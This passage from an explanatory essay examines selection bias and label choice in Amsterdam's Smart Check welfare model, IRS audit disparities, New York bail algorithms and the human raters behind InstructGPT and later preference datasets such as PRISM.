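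Training on random checks removes the selection bias. The impact assessment describes the resulting model as more effective than random selection "by definition", which is too strong, because a model can learn chance patterns in a random sample and do no better than random selection on new people. The city planned to test for this on records it had set aside. It paused development in 2023 and never used the new model. By then it had already returned to choosing people at random.

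### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen new welfare applications. At the time, caseworkers decided which applications looked suspicious and passed them to investigators. City officials wanted a model that would send fewer people for investigation and find more genuine problems among those it sent.

Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's model used only 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. The model was designed to let staff see how each feature affected the score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 faced further checks. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

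The label was "investigation-worthy", a judgement that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, and staff could have judged similar applications differently. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city had to decide what would count as bias, and Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show why this mattered:

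| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who didn't need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, even though a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The city chose the second row as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to check the people the model flagged. For the last row, it would also need to know how many unflagged applicants deserved investigation.

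By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

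### Reweighting by nationality

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training records. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases.

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western people in the training data are labelled investigation-worthy, compared with 40 of 100 Western people. Each of the 60 could count as five-sixths of a record and each of the 40 as one and a quarter records, which gives 50 in both groups. Among the people not labelled investigation-worthy, the 40 non-Western people would each count as one and a quarter records and the 60 Western people as five-sixths, which again gives 50 in both groups. The model can then no longer learn to link the label to nationality or to anything that is only a proxy for it.

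Unlike inverse-probability weighting, this method removed the difference between nationalities whether it came from biased selection, biased judgement or a real difference in applications. It also corrected only for nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against, for example, women with a migration background.

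On the city's test data, the reweighting made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, as intended. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the third row of the table grew, and so did the disadvantage for parents. The city hadn't checked whether parents were treated differently. It stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the public Algorithm Register, that the model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

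### The 2023 pilot

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were barely more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a model that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

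The excess of flags has a likely explanation. Over half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, so the model learned to expect the label far more often than it should have among ordinary applicants. If the only thing that changes between training and use is how common the label is, its scores can be corrected with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

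corrected odds = odds from the score × (odds of the label in use ÷ odds of the label in training)

If half the training cases have the label but only 7% of applicants deserve it, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The score gives odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The odds of the label are 1 in training and 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, in use, so the corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075, or 0.096. About 91 of every 100 people who scored exactly 0.56 would be wrongly flagged. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation, the city would have had to raise the threshold to 0.94.

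But 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, which differs from the share who should have been flagged. Caseworkers miss some problems, and the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of applications. The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, put the rate of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, a score of 0.56 means about a 4% chance that an application warrants investigation. If 20% of applications warranted investigation, the same score would mean a 24% chance.

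The formula may also exaggerate the problem. The people in the training data who turned out not to need investigation had still been investigated, often because they looked suspicious. Ordinary applicants probably look less suspicious, so fewer of them would reach 0.56 than the formula implies.

### Why the bias reversed

Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess of flags, but it found the reversal harder to explain. The change in how common the label was doesn't seem to be enough to explain it. In the data behind the table, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants didn't need investigation. With those proportions, for the same share of all applicants in each group to be wrongly flagged, the model would have to flag non-Dutch applicants who didn't need investigation about 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants who didn't need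 it.

Among ordinary applicants, almost no one in either group needs investigation. If the model's error rates had stayed the same, it would again have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants. The base-rate shift alone would therefore have brought back the original bias, but the pilot found the opposite bias.

Something else must have differed between the tests and the pilot. The applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023, or the staff who judged the flags may have applied a different standard. The reweighting may have fitted the test data too closely. Chance may also have contributed, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If 800 of the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a 22% gap between the sexes in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 30% of them,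 a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The available data don't settle the question. To comply with privacy law, the city ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned only totals for each group. It also couldn't reproduce the original split between its training and test data.

Smart Check never had a feedback loop, because Amsterdam stopped the pilot before retraining the model on its results. Its problems came from the original records, the label the model was trained to predict, and the differences between the people in those records and the people who apply for welfare.

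### What the cities did next

Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that their errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that this was "a bit like no decision". In March 2025, Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, said of using AI to assess applications, "We're not going to do that anymore." The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

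Rotterdam left more room to resume using its model for re-examinations. In 2024 it still described the model as paused, and in October 2025 the municipality submitted a revised framework for governing AI and algorithms to the city council.

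## Tax audits and bail decisions in the United States

Rotterdam planned to train its replacement model on people it had checked at random, but never used the model. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, audits a random sample of taxpayers alongside its targeted audits. Researchers have used the results to investigate why the agency audits Black taxpayers more often than others. Courts could not reasonably release defendants at random to see who fails to return. But New York City assigns bail hearings to judges by rota, and some judges release far more people than others, which gives researchers a partial substitute for a random sample.

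### Estimating audit rates by race

The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. It did this for about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and compared these estimates with the agency's audit records.

They turned the probabilities into audit rates in two ways. One method counts a person with a 70% chance of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black taxpayer. This mixes the two groups, so it tends to understate the gap between them. The other method fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability of being Black, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with higher estimated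 probabilities of being Black, perhaps because they have lower incomes. The researchers found both errors when they checked the methods on about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race was listed in voter records, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 times the rate of other taxpayers by the lower estimate (1.24% versus 0.43%), and at 4.7 times the rate by the higher estimate.

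Much of the racial gap in audit rates came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The IRS audited 1.45% of EITC claimants, compared with 0.31% of other taxpayers. In the study's main breakdown, about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and about 70% came from Black claimants being audited at a higher rate than other claimants. Software chose most of the EITC returns that were audited, and race was not one of its inputs.

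### Simulating other audit policies

Ordinary audit records can't fully explain the disparity, because they are selective labels. The IRS also audits about 13,500 to 15,500 randomly selected returns a year, checking almost every line. It samples some types of return more heavily than others, which researchers can correct by weighting. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014.

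The researchers treated the EITC claimants in this sample as a small population in which they already knew how much tax each person had underreported. They ranked the returns in four ways and simulated audits of the top 1.45% in each ranking. Two rankings used the true amounts, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from models that were trained on the random audits and given much the same information the IRS has when it chooses whom to audit. The audit rates below use the method that gives the lower estimate of the gap.

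| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

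The disparity reverses when the target is total underreported tax rather than overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Official documents describe the agency's main EITC audit programme as a search for people who aren't eligible for such credits. The last row of the table is close to the actual audit rates.

The two targets flag different mistakes. Auditors found that 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a child or other dependant, compared with 16% of non-Black claimants. One likely reason is that people can't claim the child of a partner they live with but haven't married, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. These mistakes can cost no more than the value of the credits, and the EITC was worth at most $6,143 in 2014. Someone who hides business income can owe far more. Non-Black claimants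 were about twice as likely as Black claimants to be among the top tenth of those who underreported business income.

### Why random audits don't fix a badly chosen label

The model in the last row learned from random audits, so past targeting didn't distort its training data. It still selected Black claimants at 2.6 times the rate of others, because the label it learned to predict was overclaimed credits. That label is a poor choice for recovering as much unpaid tax as possible, since it misses most of the money in the largest cases, but it makes more sense if the aim is to stop improper benefit payments. A random sample can't show which aim is right. Elzayn and colleagues point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other underpayments.

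A model could also predict either whether a return contains an error or how many dollars are at stake. The disparity depended on whether those dollars included tax on unreported income. The researchers found no evidence that the choice between predicting errors and predicting dollars drove it.

The label explains only part of the disparity. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits, the gap between Black and non-Black claimants would have been 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96. Prediction errors may account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to help check who can claim a child, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack information about the father.

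Changing the target would make audits more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The share of audits involving such income would rise from 3% to 93%, so the average cost would rise from about $33 to $345. The predicted-tax ranking also finds about $4,200 more underreported tax per audit than the predicted-credits ranking, so the change should more than pay for itself. In the short term, however, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants because it has a limited number of trained examiners. In 2023 it announced plans to study whether it could do more of the business audits by mail, which would be cheaper.

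Random audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS randomly audits only about one return in 10,000 each year, but these audits are unusually thorough. Audits of any kind can strain low-income families, whose refunds the IRS typically freezes until it finishes, and can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for.

Ordinary mail audits can produce unreliable labels too. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim, even though the person may have been eligible. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so a model trained on these outcomes could partly learn to predict who replies to the IRS.

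### Testing an algorithm against lenient judges

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date. Court records show this outcome only for defendants who were released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used data on 758,027 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013 to build an algorithm that predicts missed court dates. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear. This suggests that judges misjudged the risk, but they might have known the risk and still thought jail too harsh.

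To separate these explanations, the researchers compared judges who worked in the same courthouse on the same day of the week in the same month, since the rota made their defendants similar on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 76.3%.

Suppose a lenient judge and a stricter judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 830 and the stricter judge releases 760. The researchers know which of the 830 missed court dates, so they can remove the 70 whom the algorithm rates riskiest, count the missed court dates among the remaining 760, and compare that number with the stricter judge's result. They don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the algorithm selects additional people to jail only from those the lenient judge released.

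In the real data, the second most lenient fifth of judges had 9.9% fewer missed court dates than the most lenient fifth. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, the reduction would have been 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' reduction while jailing fewer than half as many extra people. The extra people the stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If the two groups of judges had differed only in how much risk they tolerated, the stricter group would have jailed the riskiest of these defendants first.

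Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the algorithm made every release decision. Missed court dates would fall by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or the number jailed would fall by about 42% with no increase in missed court dates. These figures are less certain because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. However, they got broadly similar results under much more pessimistic assumptions.

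### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the same rota to estimate how all defendants would have behaved if released. The study covered 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges, and counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct.

The method starts from the fact that misconduct rates tend to rise as judges release more people. In this hypothetical example, three judges each see 1,000 similar defendants:

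| | Released | Misconduct among those released | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 700 | 182 | 26% |
| Judge B | 800 | 232 | 29% |
| Judge C | 900 | 288 | 32% |
| Everyone released (extrapolated) | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |

Each extra 100 releases raises the misconduct rate by three percentage points, so the expected rate for a judge who released everyone is 35%. Even if the trend is not linear, the true rate for everyone must lie between 28.8% and 38.8%, because somewhere between none and all of the 100 people Judge C jailed would have committed misconduct if released.

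Among defendants whom New York judges released, the misconduct rate was 26.6% for white defendants and 33.2% for Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues estimated that if judges had released everyone, the rates would have been 34.6% and 43.6% using a flexible curve, or 33.8% and 40.0% using a straight line.

These estimates allow a comparison of white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants, and 73.4% of those released had no recorded misconduct, so about 56 of every 100 white defendants were released and complied. If about 65 of every 100 would have complied, judges released roughly 86% of the white defendants who would have complied. The same calculation gives 82% for Black defendants who would have complied. Among those who would have committed misconduct, judges released about 59% of white defendants and 53% of Black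 defendants.

After adjusting for the court and time of the hearing, white defendants' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants'. The researchers attribute at least 4.2 of those points to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the rest to differences in risk. When they used only the limits implied by judges who released about 90% of defendants, without choosing a curve, they estimated that unequal treatment accounted for between four and seven points.

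The estimates still depend on the label. If police are more likely to rearrest Black defendants who commit new crimes, the data overstate Black defendants' risk and the study understates the unequal treatment. Using only missed court dates, which should depend less on policing, gave a similar result.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used judge assignment to design bail algorithms. They report that correcting for the missing outcomes eliminated algorithmic discrimination, as they define it, and made the predictions more accurate.

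### When these methods fail

Both ways of using the rota assume that different judges see similar defendants and that a judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release. Arnold and colleagues found no statistically significant imbalance between judges' caseloads, although some of their tests came close to significance. The second assumption would be false if, for example, a judge frightened defendants into returning to court.

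Differences in judges' skill could also distort both the algorithm's test and the extrapolation. If the most lenient judges are unusually good at spotting who will return to court, the defendants they release will look safer than those a less skilled judge would release. Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence that the lenient judges had no such advantage. Arnold and colleagues checked their curves on risk scores calculated from case records, which are available for jailed defendants too. Extrapolating from the released defendants' scores came close to the true average for all defendants.

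Neither check helps much with cases that all judges treat alike. New York judges almost always deny bail for murder and a few other serious charges. These cases make up only about 0.8% of the sample, so they barely affect the citywide average, but an algorithm would have almost no outcomes to learn from for such defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the same problem for cases that officials find obvious.

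The approach also works much better for bail than it would for most fraud investigations. New York judges released 73% of the defendants in Arnold and colleagues' sample, so the extrapolation to all defendants is fairly short. Suppose the most active team at a tax agency audits 2% of returns and finds errors in half of them. Without further assumptions, the error rate across all returns could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. An agency that examines so few cases would learn far more from a random sample.

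## The hired raters of InstructGPT and later preference datasets

Courts can't release defendants at random, but AI developers could ask a random sample of people which answers they prefer. OpenAI instead hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a 2022 version of its GPT-3 language model and a forerunner of ChatGPT. It chose them partly for how closely their judgements matched those of its own researchers. The model is long out of date, but OpenAI published more about its raters than developers usually disclose today.

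### How OpenAI chose its raters

The contractors came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe four screening tests:

- Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic or political content, and OpenAI checked how often they agreed with its researchers.
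- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI again measured their agreement with researchers.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively. It used the fourth test because it couldn't legally hire people by demographic group.

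These tests can screen out careless workers, but they also select for opinion, because a careful reader who disagrees with the researchers about what is offensive could fail. Whether a person's ratings enter the data then depends partly on what those ratings would have been, so the ratings of rejected candidates are missing not at random.

Only 19 raters answered OpenAI's anonymous survey about their backgrounds. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and nine in ten had a college degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, and the raters who didn't reply may have differed from those who did.

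Any two InstructGPT raters agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. They could have split about 84 to 16 on every comparison, or been unanimous on 45% of them and evenly divided on the rest. In the second case, a single assistant could satisfy nearly everyone on the unanimous questions but not on the divided ones. OpenAI had little data to tell these patterns apart because it usually had only one contractor label each comparison, to save money. Anthropic's early raters, whom the company selected for their writing skills, agreed only 63% of the time, according to Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

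OpenAI also tested whether its model had merely learned the tastes of these contractors. It hired a second group who hadn't taken the screening tests or produced any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. In another test, the researchers divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%.

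Both results suggest that replacing one contractor with another from the same companies would have made little difference. They don't show what would have happened with a different kind of rater, such as retired people or people who don't speak English. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy, since GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT learned the preferences of its raters and of the researchers, who wrote the rating instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They don't claim that it learned "human values". OpenAI's customers also influenced what it learned, because they wrote most of the prompts used to train the reward model. For most of the project, OpenAI chose those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

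The same rater could label the same answers differently under different instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore rank a detailed answer to a dangerous request above a refusal under the first instructions and below it under the second. Raters also had to guess what the customer wanted, since they saw the prompt but not how the customer would use the answer.

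### Who rates answers in 2025 and 2026

Developers of later models have published less about their raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The developers mostly explained what form the ratings took but gave few details about how they selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might have affected the data. Chalkidis also found that developers increasingly use data generated by AI models.

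News reports give a partial picture of the people who still do this work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes Mercor, a supplier of AI training data whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One of them, whom the article calls Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the field. She wrote sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria for a good answer, but managers never told her whose model she was helping to train. In her next job she graded a chatbot's conversations with real users, partly on whether its tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

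Some of these jobs pay very well. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights lawyers. But the pool of workers also depends on who needs the work. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

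Expert raters are useful when an answer can be right or wrong. A lawyer can spot a misstatement of the law that most people would miss, so a representative sample of the public would be a poor substitute. But lawyers may not share their clients' preferences about how blunt or cautious an answer should be, and hiring raters with more expertise doesn't solve that problem.

OpenAI also consulted the public directly for *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers to at least five prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that it had told to apply its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and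 conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure may be inflated, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences. It could partly reflect agreement between the panel and earlier raters. OpenAI acknowledged that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias and that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. It used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec, and its staff decided which ones to adopt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a follow-up dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from the crowd, so that other researchers can examine which answer people preferred and why.

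### Opinions before and after feedback training

If the choice of raters matters, training on their feedback might move a model's opinions towards those of some groups and away from others. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer.

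Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far a model's answers are from a group's. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first option on a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always picks the second option is one step away of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that always picks the fourth scores 0. The table gives average scores for davinci, an OpenAI model without feedback training, and text-davinci-003, a later one with it.

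| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Davinci, the model without feedback training, was about equally close to liberals and very conservative people, while the later model was noticeably closer to liberals than to the very conservative. The closest income group was the poorest for davinci and the richest for the later model. But the later model was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. Santurkar and colleagues found that it usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Reinforcement learning with a loose penalty could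 have this effect by turning a modest majority among raters into a near-certain answer.

The groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the InstructGPT raters in some ways, notably in being highly educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. The two models in the table also differed in other aspects of their training. All nine models, including those with no feedback training, represented Americans aged 65 and over poorly, so the absence of older raters can't be the whole explanation. AI21's feedback-trained model remained similar to the models without feedback training, which suggests that feedback doesn't always shift opinions in this way.

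### How the choice of people changes the ranking of models

The public PRISM dataset allows a more direct test of the rater pool's effect because it records who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, saw up to four answers from different models and rated each from "terrible" to "perfect".

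The researchers ranked the models by how often each beat the others, using a subset of participants who had the same mix of conversation types. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. Meta's llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people also varied considerably. The groups also asked about different things, but disagreements persisted among people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

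Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels of different sizes and backgrounds from their British and American samples, let each panel pick its highest-rated model, and checked how other participants had rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to choose poorly. In the American sample, all-male panels tended to choose models that served the population less well than those chosen by mixed panels.

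All-white panels tended to choose models that the American sample as a whole rated higher than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. But these choices left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random.

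The experiment was about choosing between finished models, so it doesn't measure how different raters would have changed a model during training. But a reward model trained on the same ratings would also learn the panel's preferences.

### When most raters prefer the less popular answer

Suppose a common question has two answers, A and B, and 60% of the affected population prefer B but 70% of the raters prefer A. An assistant that starts by giving the two answers equally often ends up giving A 97% of the time under a loose penalty (τ = 0.25), as in the earlier example of a 70–30 split.

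After training, a person chosen at random from the affected population gets the answer they prefer only 41% of the time, down from 50% before. If the raters had matched the population, the assistant would have given B about 84% of the time, and people would have got their preferred answer 57% of the time. The training works as intended in both cases, but with these unrepresentative raters it leaves most people worse off than no training.

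Hiring more raters from the same pool would make the developers more confident in the wrong figure without correcting it. The share who prefer A would usually fall between 61% and 79% in a sample of 100, and between 69% and 71% in a sample of 10,000.

Repeating the exercise also doesn't make the ratings more skewed. If the developers recruit another 100 people from the same pool and tastes in the pool haven't changed, about 70% will choose A again. The assistant will again give A 97% of the time, as long as the penalty is measured from the same starting model.

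If the developers instead used the newly trained assistant as the starting model for the second round, A's share would rise to 99.9%, even though the raters were no more biased than before. But people would still get their preferred answer about 40% of the time, so nearly all the harm would have come from the first round.

### Reweighting the raters

Developers can sometimes correct a skewed pool by giving more weight to ratings from underrepresented groups. This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, and pollsters routinely do something similar. Suppose that the disagreement in the example comes from age:

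| | Under 35 | 35 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Raters who prefer A | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Share of the affected population | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Weight for each rater | 0.25 | 4 | – |
| Weighted votes for A | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Weighted votes for B | 4 | 56 | 60 |

Each weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. The weighted votes split 40 to 60, as in the population, so the reward model would rank B first.

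This correction makes the result less precise because it relies heavily on 20 older raters. With samples of this size, the estimated support for A could easily fall anywhere between 24% and 56%, so the developers couldn't be sure that most people preferred B. They would need to recruit more older people, and then they might not need such large weights.

Weighting cannot help a group with no raters, such as people aged 65 and over, who were absent from OpenAI's survey of its contractors. More groups are likely to have no raters when developers try to match several characteristics at once. Five age bands, two sexes and six regions make 60 combinations, more than the number of contractors OpenAI hired.

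Even a group with plenty of raters may be misrepresented. Older people who do online rating work might have different views from those who don't. If only 10% of all older people preferred A, compared with 30% of the older raters, the true figure for the population would be 24%, but the weighted estimate would still be 40%. Kirk and colleagues had a simpler version of this problem. They recruited British and American samples to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the samples were still somewhat skewed, and the researchers could only partly correct them.

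Developers must also decide which people the weights should represent. If the weights match the whole population, a small minority has little influence, even over answers that mainly affect its members. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. They also raised the possibility of training different models for groups with different values, since no single model can satisfy everyone. In the example, even a perfectly weighted pool would favour an answer that 40% of people don't want.

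### Whether the ratings are stable

All of these corrections assume that raters have preferences to measure. In one extreme case, Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

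Random answers would do limited damage in the worked example. If 40 of the 100 raters tossed a coin and 50 of the other 60 chose A, A would still get 70 votes on average. The coin tosses make A's lead smaller than it is among raters with real preferences, but on average they can't reverse it.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. This helps explain why so many verdicts on harmfulness flipped when the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters.

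The new verdicts were not necessarily better. Someone who gives nearly every prompt the maximum score will look consistent, so a filter for consistency might favour severe raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so reweighting by age or nationality is unlikely to fix it. A more direct approach would be to show raters some of the same comparisons twice and measure how often they change their minds.

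Working conditions might also shift raters' judgements in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under prolonged stress may start to reward different answers, such as more emotionally validating ones. These effects would tend to cancel out if they ran in different directions, but not if raters shared them. For example, if raters choose a comforting answer 50% of the time when rested and 65% of the time when strained, and give 40% of their ratings while strained, the average is 56%, however many raters the company hires.

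Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and propose an audit to test it. They do not claim that it has affected any particular model. Most of the public evidence on strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see disturbing material, and much less of it concerns workers who compare ordinary answers. Katya, the Mercor worker, described grading conversations until she had to sleep because she feared the job would disappear as suddenly as her last one. Her account makes the hypothesis plausible, but testing it would require records of working hours and previous tasks, which AI companies and their suppliers rarely publish.

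## The Community Alignment study of what raters are shown

Even if raters were well rested and represented everyone affected, they could choose only among the answers they were shown, which a model usually writes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an assistant, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, raters can't show a preference for a religious one.

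Choosing the candidate answers is therefore a selection step, like choosing which streets to patrol. An answer that no rater sees leaves no record, just as police discover no crimes on a street they don't patrol. Unlike an unpatrolled area in the Oakland urn model, though, an unseen answer doesn't lose points for being absent, because a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers that raters saw. The model estimates the unseen answer's score from similar answers, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

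### What people chose and what models wrote

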